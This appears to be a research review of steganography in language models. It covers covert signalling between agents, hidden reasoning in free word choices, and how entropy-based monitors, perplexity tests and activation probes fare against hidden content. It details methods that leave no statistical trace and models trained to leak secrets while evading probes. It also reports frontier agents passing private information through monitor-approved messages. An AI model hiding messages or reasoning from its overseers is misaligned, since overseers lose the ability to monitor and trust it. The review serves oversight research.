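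The entropy bound applies to hidden messages that leave the model's distribution unchanged. A teacher with a trait has a different distribution, so transfer without randomness doesn't violate the bound. The more relevant quantity is KL divergence. Liu and colleagues score each response by how much higher its log-probability is under the teacher's trait prompt than under neutral prompts. Averaged over the teacher's own responses, this score equals the average KL divergence between the teacher with the trait prompt and the teacher with each neutral prompt.

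A response with a tiny score can still contribute to the student's drift. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a response's score barely predicted the effect of one training update on the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they sorted the responses into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 steps. Some of the increase comes from averaging over a group, which removes noise, but training also averages over many examples.

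### Number messages in games

Subliminal learning needs a training run, so it can't explain how two agents might signal during a single task. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of signalling more directly, using pairs of GPT-4o agents in four standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, an agent wrote ten numbers for its partner. In one condition, the researchers told the agents to communicate through the numbers but gave them no code. In another, the agents wrote numbers for no stated purpose, and in a third, a random number generator supplied the numbers instead.

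The researchers pooled all the numbers from each condition and divided the entropy by its maximum possible value, so 1 means the numbers were used equally often. The table gives the range across the four games when the agents played a single round.

| Source of the numbers | Decimal | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to communicate | 0.39–0.54 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Agents given no purpose | 0.96 | 0.96 |
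| Random number generator | 0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |

Deliberate signals thus had lower entropy than random ones, especially in decimal. Here too, the entropy is that of the pooled numbers, not the model's next-token distribution. Low entropy also doesn't prove that the agents had a code, because they may have been repeating numbers from their instructions. The numbers they chose most often were mostly payoffs from the games. In Harmony, a game where cooperating is always best, 65% of the decimal numbers were 5.

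If a code had formed through play, it should have become more visible over ten rounds. Decimal entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.21 in Harmony but rose in two of the other games.

The signals did little to increase cooperation. When a cooperative agent played a single round with a selfish one, decimal messages reduced cooperation in two games. For repeated play, Buscemi and colleagues compared the round-to-round changes in cooperation under each condition with those when the agents could talk in English. The correlation was 0.49 for decimal signals and 0.44 with no messages, so most of the resemblance came from the games themselves. For hexadecimal signals, which use more symbols, it was only 0.38. None of these measures shows whether an agent could predict its partner's next move from the numbers.

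The agents had enough capacity to signal their plans. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the pooled decimal numbers had an entropy of at least 1.8 bits each. Ten independent numbers at that rate could carry 18 bits, and announcing a plan to cooperate or defect takes one. The agents could choose the numbers freely and were told to use that freedom, but they had no reliable way to agree on what the numbers meant.

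### Signals learned from reward

Agents without a shared convention can develop one through feedback. If the receiver acts on its guess about what a message means and both agents learn whether the result was good, they can keep the interpretations that work and drop the others. Dineen, Ren and colleagues reported in *Despite Instructions* (September 2026) that some frontier agents, rewarded for success at a shared task, began passing private information through messages that a monitor had approved.

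These experiments support different conclusions about what models do. Subliminal learning is accidental. The convention for the signal is in the weights the copies share, and one copy picks the signal up by being trained on the other's output, so the transfer is no evidence that either copy is trying to communicate. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether agents can build a code when instructed to, and found at best weak evidence that GPT-4o can. Signalling learned from reward requires repeated contact and a shared incentive, which are ordinary among agents that work together, but it doesn't require a training run or an instruction to signal.

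## Can a model hide its reasoning in its free choices?

A model could in principle carry out a calculation through small word choices in a text about something else, because each new token depends on everything it has already written. Two agents need a shared code to signal to each other, but a model signalling to itself already has one, because the same network writes and reads the text. Anyone reading its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour would see only the innocent text.

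### Messages, codes and hidden reasoning

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has, such as digits from its prompt, in ordinary-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a notation that readers can't follow, without disguising it as ordinary text. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another.

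A model might answer a question about train speeds while secretly tracking whether a series of coin flips has produced an odd or even number of heads. At each hidden step, it has to read the previous result (odd or even) from its own text, update it, record the new result in its next words, and still write a sensible sentence about trains. Hidden messaging requires only the last two of these jobs, and encoded reasoning requires only the first three. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the combined task is hard because the model must do all four in one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces a token, but they did not test this explanation.

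Steganographic reasoning would invalidate a common safety argument. The argument is that if a harmful task takes more steps than a model can do internally, and those steps don't appear in its chain of thought, the model probably isn't doing the task. Nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Schulz and colleagues suggest this may be because training rarely rewards it, because models have little control over their chains of thought, or because the skill is hard to learn.

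The second reason is getting weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as a safeguard. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found by December that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they could rarely do so for tens of thousands of words.

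### Testing whether models can learn it

Schulz and colleagues tested the third reason. They had the models hide a calculation in their ordinary answers with chain of thought switched off, so poor control of the chain of thought couldn't explain a failure.

The simpler hidden calculation was a running sum that wraps round at 2 or 3. A network can compute such sums in parallel without writing anything down, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used hidden notes. The harder calculation was a shell game, where the model tracks a ball under one of five cups through a series of moves. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball internally through arbitrarily long sequences.

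The visible tasks were real chatbot requests, short maths problems and a packing problem. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and answers scoring 3 or less counted as covert. The monitor did not know the encoding scheme or see the line in which the model reported its hidden result. For comparison, the models also did the hidden calculation on its own, once with no written reasoning and once with ordinary reasoning.

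#### Prompting

Eight models received instructions and worked examples for ten-step sequences, with chatbot requests as the visible task. Messaging often worked. In one setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded 87% of the given values correctly, with an average suspiciousness of 1.2. For steganographic reasoning, hardly any combination of model and scheme was both accurate and covert. The models typically got the first few values right and then did no better than chance, as if they had worked out those first values internally and only copied them into the text.

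In the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning. On the two-state sum, GPT-5.5 got all 49 of its covert answers right, compared with 45 of 50 without written reasoning. This is weak evidence, because it was the only such gain among many comparisons and the model could nearly solve the task anyway.

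#### Reinforcement learning

Schulz and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with rewards for recording the hidden values correctly and for producing output that looked innocent. The visible task was a maths problem, and the hidden one was a two-state sum over five steps. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Steganographic reasoning stalled, with encoding accuracy at 69% after 760 training steps, compared with 50% for chance. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%, and the results by position roughly fit that pattern.

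The model still did poorly at steganographic reasoning when it designed its own schemes instead of using the researchers'. It reached only 54% to 59%, compared with 98% for encoded reasoning and 99% for messaging.

#### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the model happens to produce it. Fine-tuning on correct examples avoids this problem. The table gives the number of training steps each model took to reach 95% encoding accuracy. For models that never reached 95%, it gives the number of steps tried and the final accuracy.

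| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Over 19,000 (50%) |
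| Inkling | 1,000 | Over 2,000 (36%) | Not run | Not run |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Two of the five failures are inconclusive, because Inkling on the sum and Qwen on the shell game had only twice their messaging budget, less than any successful run needed.

The skill can also appear suddenly. Qwen got no nine-step sums entirely right in tests until training step 4,300. Its accuracy was still below 10% at about step 9,500, but about 900 steps later it was above 90%. A developer who tested it halfway through training would have concluded that it couldn't learn the task.

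### The exception

The packing problem gave a different result. The model is told to fill a bag with valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, by trying a series of arbitrary packings and reporting the best. Nothing in the task determines which packings to try, so the model can use those choices to record hidden values.

With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 steps of a two-state sum correctly. Its final hidden answer was right 92% of the time. Without written reasoning, it was right 46% of the time, which is no better than chance. The other eight models tested fell to chance before the end of the sequence.

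Reinforcement learning also worked, taking Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from chance to 100% encoding accuracy on nine steps within about 20 training steps. When only the final answer was rewarded, as in ordinary training, this model learned nothing in 40 steps. With the same reward, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30 and learned to record every intermediate value, although no reward depended on it. But it was not covert by the study's own standard. Its average suspiciousness was 5.2 and had fallen only to about 4 when training stopped.

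With fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model reached 99% in 50 steps. It had learned messaging by the first test, at step 25.

A weakness of GPT-5.5's result is that the model had to answer at once in the comparison without written reasoning, while the packing answer gave it a long stretch of text during which it could compute internally. A fairer comparison would have it write an ordinary packing answer before giving the hidden result. The other models had the same extra text and still failed, so extra text alone isn't enough, but GPT-5.5 may use it better.

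### Are free choices the limiting resource?

The packing result suggests that hidden reasoning depends partly on how many free choices a text offers, but a shortage of hidden bits didn't stop the models elsewhere. In the reinforcement learning runs, messaging and reasoning used the same kind of visible task, the same scheme and the same number of hidden values. Messaging was nearly perfect, so the text had enough capacity. Twenty-four two-state values take only 24 bits, while the 500-token response in the earlier example could hold 158.

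*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with harder problems. Five Claude and GPT models answered everyday questions while secretly trying to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that it solved with ordinary reasoning but failed when answering directly. A response counted as a success only if it gave the right hidden answer and got past a monitor, on a problem that the model also failed when it wrote 400 full stops before answering. The success rate was usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any combination of model and problem type.

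Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with the full stops, problem by problem. With Claude Opus 4.6, there were 128 cases where only the full stops succeeded and none where only hidden reasoning did. The closest result was for GPT-5.4-mini, with 14 cases where only the full stops succeeded and 11 where only hidden reasoning did. The comparison favoured the full stops, because they needed only a correct answer while the hidden reasoning also had to get past the monitor. It still shows that the hidden text gave these models no practical advantage.

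In a second experiment, Karpov asked 34 models to hide a simple number sequence in an answer, with no reasoning required. When the sequence had four digits in total, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right 54% of the time. It got every sequence of eight single-digit numbers right, but its accuracy fell to 12% at fifty digits. Karpov concludes that models are limited by having to reason and hide information at the same time, and the messaging results of Schulz and colleagues support this.

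Free choices seem to help by reducing that load. When a model can try any packing, it doesn't have to work to keep the visible answer correct at that point, so the remaining task is much like encoded reasoning. The useful choices are therefore those that nothing else depends on. A choice that determines how the visible answer continues could have just as much entropy but be much harder to use.

Schulz and colleagues did not measure next-token entropy or vary it while holding the visible task fixed. Their general schemes used features of the text that ordinary answers seldom vary, so entropy there is probably low, while an arbitrary yes-or-no choice should have close to 1 bit of entropy. But the packing answers were also more repetitive, with a regular place for each hidden value. A better test would keep the packing problem and dictate some of the choices, to see whether hidden reasoning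 gets worse when the model has fewer free choices.

A model can be nearly certain about a choice that the visible task leaves free. Qwen sampled its tokens at temperature 1 and reached 100% encoding accuracy on the packing task, so it must have given nearly all the probability to the option that recorded the hidden value. Its entropy at that token was therefore close to zero, even though the choice looks like a coin flip to someone who doesn't know the value.

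As an example from outside the laboratory, Schulz and colleagues point to the arbitrary choices AI agents make in their work, such as variable names, which account for many of the high-entropy tokens in code.

### An earlier sign of hidden reasoning

The main earlier evidence came from *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025), which found that models normally couldn't hide even short messages from a monitor, but could if they had a private scratchpad and could agree on a scheme. In another test, GPT-4.5 had to track a direction through 3 to 12 instructions while answering an unrelated question. It gave the right final direction 75.6% of the time with one hidden scheme, 75.5% with another and 72.1% with none. Each figure comes from 1,200 responses, so the gain is about two standard errors.

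GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models of similar ability. The instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the tracking task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding this explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. One scheme had no advantage over the improved baseline in any model, while the other still helped two. In a larger follow-up, the gains were 5.3 points for Qwen3-235B and 3.7 for GPT-5-nano.

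The remaining gain didn't come from hidden notes. When the researchers decoded the text, the notes matched the true directions no more often than chance, and responses with more accurate notes were no more likely to be correct. Extra room to write doesn't explain the gain either. On the longest sequences, Qwen3-235B scored 58.3% with the scheme, 48.6% when it wrote a full answer first, and 49.9% with the improved baseline. Schulz and colleagues think that trying to follow the scheme makes a model go through the task one move at a time, even if it records nothing, but they haven't tested this.

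### Does corrupting the hidden trace change the answer?

A model may compute the intermediate values of a calculation internally and write them down afterwards, so a text can contain every value without having been used in the calculation. To test whether the model relies on the written values, researchers change one of them and let the model continue. The error should carry through to the later values if the model relies on the text, but those values should be correct if it computes internally.

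Schulz and colleagues did this with eight models that had learned steganographic reasoning in training. They changed each of nine positions 20 times. In the two packing runs, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error. The table gives the results for five of the six fine-tuned models, averaged over all positions.

| Model and hidden task | Followed the error | Returned to the true value | Neither |
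|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, sum | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, sum | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Inkling-Small, shell game | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120B, shell game | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, shell game | 32% | 31% | 37% |

Random guessing would put a third of the values in each column for the sum. For the shell game, it would put 20% in each of the first two columns and 60% in the last. Inkling-Small therefore clearly read its trace on both tasks. The gpt-oss-120B model also read its trace to some extent, since it followed the error about twice as often as random guessing would but returned to the true value no more often than guessing would. Nemotron-3-Super mostly recomputed the sum.

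These averages depend heavily on early errors because more values come after them. Errors in the first four positions account for 26 of every 36 later values. For example, on the sum, the sixth model, Qwen, followed an error in the first position only 2.5% of the time and one in the fourth 45% of the time, but it followed later errors 80% to 95% of the time. Apparently, it could redo three or four steps internally and relied on its notes after that. Models that failed to learn steganographic reasoning also broke down after the first few values.

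Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reasoned through their traces. A model would not normally write anything like an altered trace, so the test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. They did not run the test on GPT-5.5, so the gain in accuracy is the only evidence that it reasoned through its trace to reach the 92% result.

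The same test gives mixed results for ordinary, readable reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserting hints into the reasoning of three models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. But in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing one kind of step with text from another problem lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for other steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises the possibility that corruption does damage only because it hits the place where the answer is written. Schulz and colleagues largely avoid this problem by tracking the error in later intermediate values as well as in the final answer.

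A related test found no reasoning hidden in the model's text, in a setting that rewarded hiding it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to answer two maths questions in one response and penalised any visible work on the second question in its reasoning about the first. The model got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting its reasoning about the first question lowered that to 94.4%, but replacing the reasoning with a single random token fully restored accuracy, so the model needed something in that position but the content made no difference.

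### Reasoning that leaves nothing in the words

A model can also compute internally while its output carries no information about the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by placing filler, a fixed sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. The sequence was the same for every question, so it had zero entropy and could not carry a hidden message. The extra tokens helped because the network does more computation as it processes them.

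Filler can also help a model follow a secret instruction. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to withhold its answer whenever the true product was odd, which the model had to work out before writing anything. It withheld the answer in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it. Filler made no significant difference on two harder rules.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran a version of the corruption test on this wordless computation. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations, from 31% to 61%. The researchers then replaced the model's internal values at the filler positions with those from a similar question. The visible text stayed identical, but the answer changed 34.7% of the time, and in 6.4% of cases it became the answer to the other question. The computation at those positions therefore affected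 the result. Some of the benefit may not come from work on the question, because Baherwani and colleagues found one setting in which filler helped even when its positions couldn't attend to the question.

The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down is limited, but the limit is rising quickly. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind those tests, finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

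OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction to better reasoning without writing anything down. Models that predict text better also tend to be less uncertain about each token. Better prediction could therefore reduce the room for hidden reasoning in a model's words while increasing how much the model can work out without them.

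## Can a monitor catch hidden content by watching only high-entropy tokens?

A monitor might save effort by inspecting only high-entropy tokens, where the model could plausibly have written something else, but it won't necessarily catch most hidden content. The tokens with the most room for a message aren't always the ones with the most evidence of it. The argument for such a monitor is that hidden bits require entropy and that most of a text's entropy sits in a small share of its tokens. Both premises hold up fairly well for methods that leave the model's distribution unchanged.

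### What the skipped tokens can hold

In the earlier 500-token example, the 400 near-certain tokens hold 8 of the 158 bits on average. That is too little for a sentence but enough for a yes-or-no answer, which takes one bit and might determine whether another agent goes ahead with a plan. Forking tokens can also fall below an entropy threshold.

How much entropy a monitor skips depends on its threshold. Guan and colleagues found almost no entropy in the lowest 60% of reasoning tokens, so a monitor that watches the top 40% misses little. Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.672 nats keeps only the top 20%. A monitor using it would skip an 80/20 choice between two tokens, which has an entropy of 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits. If a response contained a hundred such choices, the monitor would skip 72 bits.

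All these figures assume a careful method that avoids improbable tokens. A cruder method can insert them anywhere, even where the model gave one token nearly all the probability, so the entropy limit doesn't apply to it.

As with steering, an entropy threshold saves little computation by itself, because a monitor has to run a model over the whole text to find the uncertain tokens. Fleshman (2026, *STEALTH*) timed one such pass at 44 to 69 milliseconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1% of the time the models took to write the text. Skipping tokens makes sense only if the next stage takes a lot of work, such as having a person review every suspicious choice.

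### Careful hiding leaves nothing to find

If a method gives texts with hidden messages exactly the model's ordinary distribution, then any rule for selecting tokens, by entropy or otherwise, produces the same distribution of selected tokens with or without a message. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary texts will also flag 5% of texts with messages. If the method generates its random numbers from a key, the same holds for any test that runs in a practical amount of time.

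Fleshman checked this with comments that a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model wrote on news articles, using 2,000 comments with hidden messages and 2,000 ordinary ones per model. A classifier that read only the text separated the two with an AUROC between 0.498 and 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. A stronger detector, which had the writer's own model and used each token's probability and rank and the entropy of its distribution, scored between 0.48 and 0.52. That is within noise, because the same detector scored between 0.48 and 0.54 when it compared two ways of sampling ordinary text. *STEAD* (2026) also tested neural detectors on another provably secure scheme, and their error rate approached 50%, the rate for guessing.

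To check that the null result didn't just reflect a detector that can't detect anything, Fleshman also tested a deliberately crude method that rounds the model's probabilities to 12 bits. The detector with the writer's model found it in all three model families, with an AUROC of up to 0.67. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.67 means catching only about 15% of such comments at a false-positive rate of 5%. Combining the scores of about 28 comments by one writer would raise the detection rate to 95%. For the careful method, no number of comments would help unless the monitor had information beyond the text, such as the random numbers that the sampler should have used.

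### Confident tokens can hold the best evidence

Ignoring near-certain tokens helped the watermark detectors described earlier because they had the key and were designed for a known method that hardly affected those tokens. A monitor looking for an unknown method has no key and can't assume that the method hardly affects near-certain tokens.

An improbable choice at a confident token can be very strong evidence, because the same shift in probability produces a higher KL divergence there than at a 50/50 choice. In the 500-token example, the unlikely option at each of the 400 near-certain tokens has a probability of about 0.19%, so an ordinary response contains 0.76 unlikely options on average. If a crude method of hiding content raised the rate to 2%, the average would be eight. A monitor that flags responses with four or more would catch about 96% of the altered responses and fewer than 1%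 of ordinary ones. A monitor that checks only the other 100 tokens would miss all this evidence.

A monitor limited to uncertain tokens would have more mixed results on the fake texts of Norelli and Bronstein. In real text, a model's first-choice tokens often come where it is very confident. Their method scatters first choices according to the hidden text, so many of them land where the model is unsure and have lower probabilities. These misplaced first choices account for most of the fake text's overall loss of probability. The monitor could detect some of them, but it would miss the absence of "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius", because the model is confident there.

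Fleshman also ran a test that counts extremely unlikely tokens and compares the count with the number expected from ordinary sampling. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for three definitions of "extremely unlikely". A positive number means too few such tokens, and a negative number means too many. Each row pools comments from all three models. The ordinary and distribution-preserving rows each contain about 880,000 tokens.

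| Text | Below 1 in 65,000 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages, distribution preserved | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hidden messages, 16-bit rounding | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Hidden messages, 12-bit rounding | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, standard software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

The test easily catches the 12-bit method. It also flags ordinary text, because a widely used sampling routine adds up probabilities at limited precision and under-samples the rarest tokens. With the middle definition and an alarm threshold of four standard deviations, the monitor would flag this ordinary text but miss the 16-bit messages.

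This evidence also accumulates slowly. Ordinary sampling should produce only about 74 tokens with a probability below 1 in 17 million in the whole pool, or one for every 24 responses of 500 tokens. Fleshman doesn't separate these tokens by the entropy of their position, so the test can't show how many of them an entropy threshold would discard.

### Whose probabilities?

A monitor needs a model and a context to calculate entropy, and the result depends on both. Even with the right model, the hardware slightly affects the result. When Fleshman ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, an average of between 0.8% and 1.4% of the probability at each position moved from some tokens to others. Fleshman notes that this variation is largest for mid-range probabilities, which occur at the uncertain tokens that the proposed monitor would watch.

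Differences this small rarely matter in one text, but they add up over many. Fleshman showed that someone with two copies of a model, running at different numerical precisions, can tell which copy wrote a large enough set of comments. A monitor sensitive enough to detect faint traces of a hidden message could therefore raise a false alarm after a harmless software change.

Using a different model is much worse. Fleshman fed the same random numbers to models from different families, and they chose different tokens at 34% to 38% of the positions where their tokenizers split the text the same way. A bound that Fleshman cites implies that the two models' distributions differ by at least a fifth of the probability on average. The prompt matters too, since the entropy-based watermark detectors of Lu and colleagues lost about 70% of their advantage without it.

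Watching only high-entropy tokens can also fail when a model has learned to encode something from its prompt. In the packing task of Schulz and colleagues, the trained model gave probabilities near 1 to choices that would look random to anyone who didn't know the hidden values. A monitor that runs the same model with the same prompt would measure low entropy at these tokens and skip them. To find them, it needs probabilities from a model that isn't given the hidden values or hasn't learned the code.

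A monitor could use the original model, before fine-tuning, as its baseline, but a difference from it would prove little because even harmless fine-tuning changes a model's distribution. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) make this argument in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* about models secretly trained to leak information from their prompts. Most of the models they trained this way wrote coherent text, with changes in perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) and KL divergence that the researchers consider typical of heavy fine-tuning.

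One of their calculations puts the minimum KL divergence for hiding 10 bits in every token at about 0.026 nats, far less than fine-tuning usually causes. This figure is too low. Hiding 10 bits per token requires a choice among 1,024 groups of tokens at each position, yet the calculation assumes that the most likely token in the required group always has a probability of 30%. At most three tokens can be that likely at any one position, so the required group would usually contain only unlikely tokens, and choosing one would cause a much larger divergence. Their experiments support a much smaller claim because they hid only one bit per token.

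### Perplexity as a warning sign

If hidden messages make a text harder to predict, a monitor could look for text with unusually high perplexity. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) tested this on 300 texts in which a Claude model had hidden short messages by rewriting sentences. The test used Binoculars, a score designed to detect machine-written text. Binoculars divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity under one model by a similar quantity that involves a second model.

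The texts with messages had an average score of 1.649, and paraphrased versions of the same texts averaged 1.338. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million trials, but a single text's score is weak evidence of whether it contains a message. The score fell after paraphrasing in only 63.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 1.23 and 0.73, so the groups overlap heavily.

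Shportko gives no false-positive or miss rate, and the experiment doesn't show how ordinary text would score, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a monitor. Both groups started as texts with hidden messages, and a second model could still recover 54.8% of the hidden symbols after paraphrasing, compared with 12.5% by chance. Paraphrasing could also lower the score just by smoothing awkward sentences.

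Shportko also offers a theorem that hiding a message in a text must increase its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the text. The theorem concerns an original text and a rewritten one with the same meaning, which here means that a short, fixed program can produce either text from a shared description. The proof then assumes that such a program can also recover the description from the rewritten text. If the description can be recovered from the original in the same way, the original determines the rewritten text and so the message in it, which contradicts the proof's later assumption that the message is independent of the original. The theorem therefore can't support a general minimum for how detectable hidden messages are. Distribution-preserving schemes are a counterexample to any such minimum, because their texts are on average exactly as complex as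 ordinary output.

### Looking inside the model

A monitor can inspect the model's activations instead of its words. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas trained versions of Llama-8B and Ministral-8B to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt through the next 32 tokens, one bit per token. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the hidden bits from the activations. At the final layer, the probes were right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the trained models and about 60% of the time for the original ones. These probes require knowledge of how the model assigns bits to tokens, but a second type estimates the secret itself without it.

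The researchers also trained models on a scrambled version of the secret, which nobody could decode from the output. The bit probes distinguished these models from the originals in only three of eight cases. The probes that estimated the secret did better, failing mainly on the version of Ministral in which training had changed all the weights.

A probe's accuracy measures how well it reads bits or secrets, not how often an alarm based on it would be wrong. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) went further and set an alarm threshold, chosen to give false positives 5% of the time. They trained five models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to leak 32-bit secrets and tested each with two probes, one linear and one a small neural network. A probe flagged a model only if the secret was easier to read than in the original model at every layer they tracked.

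| Models tested | Flagged by the linear probe | Flagged by the neural probe | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to leak | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Also trained to avoid detection | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The evasive models still transmitted the whole secret correctly 58% to 79% of the time. They also evaded the neural probe, although their training had used only linear probes. Their average scores on ordinary benchmarks were 1 to 8 points lower than the original models' scores.

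Westphal and colleagues then found a way to detect the evasive models. They argue that to evade detection, a model has to mix the secret with the free variation in how people phrase a request, so that neither can be read without the other. To remove most of that variation, they used test prompts that all followed one sentence pattern and differed only in topic. Both types of probe could then distinguish all five evasive models from the originals. This is the reverse of the proposal to watch high-entropy tokens, since detection improved when the prompts had less freedom. But the researchers hadn't trained the models to evade this narrower test, so it may fail against models that are.

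Five models are also a small sample. A method that catches only 55% of such models would still catch all five one time in twenty. The 5% false-positive rate comes from repeated tests of the original models, so it doesn't measure how often the probes would flag harmlessly fine-tuned models, which deployed monitors would encounter all the time.

#### Decoding the reasoning

Probes of this kind need examples with known secrets. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried to read encoded reasoning without such examples. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write its chain of thought in a simple substitution cipher and its answers in English. They then applied the logit lens, which scores the vocabulary using activations from an earlier layer as if they came from the last one. Around layer 58, the top-scoring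 token was often the English word that the model was about to write in cipher.

A small model turned these words into readable paragraphs, and a larger one graded how well they matched the real reasoning on 50 questions. The grades were well above those for the undecoded text, but they are not error rates, and the study doesn't test whether a monitor could use the paragraphs to identify bad behaviour. The transcripts improved when Fang and Marks kept only tokens with a high lens score, where the internal signal was strong.

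The cipher is also an easy case. Anyone can see that the text is encoded, and the model was trained on direct translations of its own English reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep thinking in English. Fang and Marks warn that a code developed through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely.

### The steganographic gap

Most of these methods look for anything unusual, so they need a sample of normal text for comparison. This is circular for a model's reasoning, because collecting a sample without hidden content requires already knowing which reasoning has none. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measuring what a text helps its readers to do.

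They compare two readers. The receiver may know the code, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do the same task, once with the text and once without it. Let Z be the text, X the other information they have, and Y the correct answer. U(Y | X) is the highest average score a reader can reach from X alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the highest with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the improvement:

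I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the receiver's improvement and the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

Suppose the task is to name the result of a coin flip, and seeing the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, which means the sentinel can't use three-quarters of what the receiver can.

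Cachin's definition requires a distribution of innocent text, but this formula uses the sentinel as the baseline instead. The gap can therefore, in principle, reveal a message that leaves no statistical trace, provided the receiver acts on it. The gap measures how much hidden information helps the receiver with its task, not how many bits are hidden. One hidden bit that gives the result of a coin flip raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points, while a thousand bits irrelevant to the task produce no gap.

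#### Does the measure behave as it should?

Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips. One model learned no codewords for heads and tails, one learned two, and one learned the same two plus two more.

| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
| Same model as the sentinel | Same model as the receiver | About 0 |

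The gap was largest when the sentinel had none of the codewords and vanished when the two readers were the same. The number of missing codewords alone doesn't predict the results, because the sentinel lacked two in both the 0.70 and the 0.29 case.

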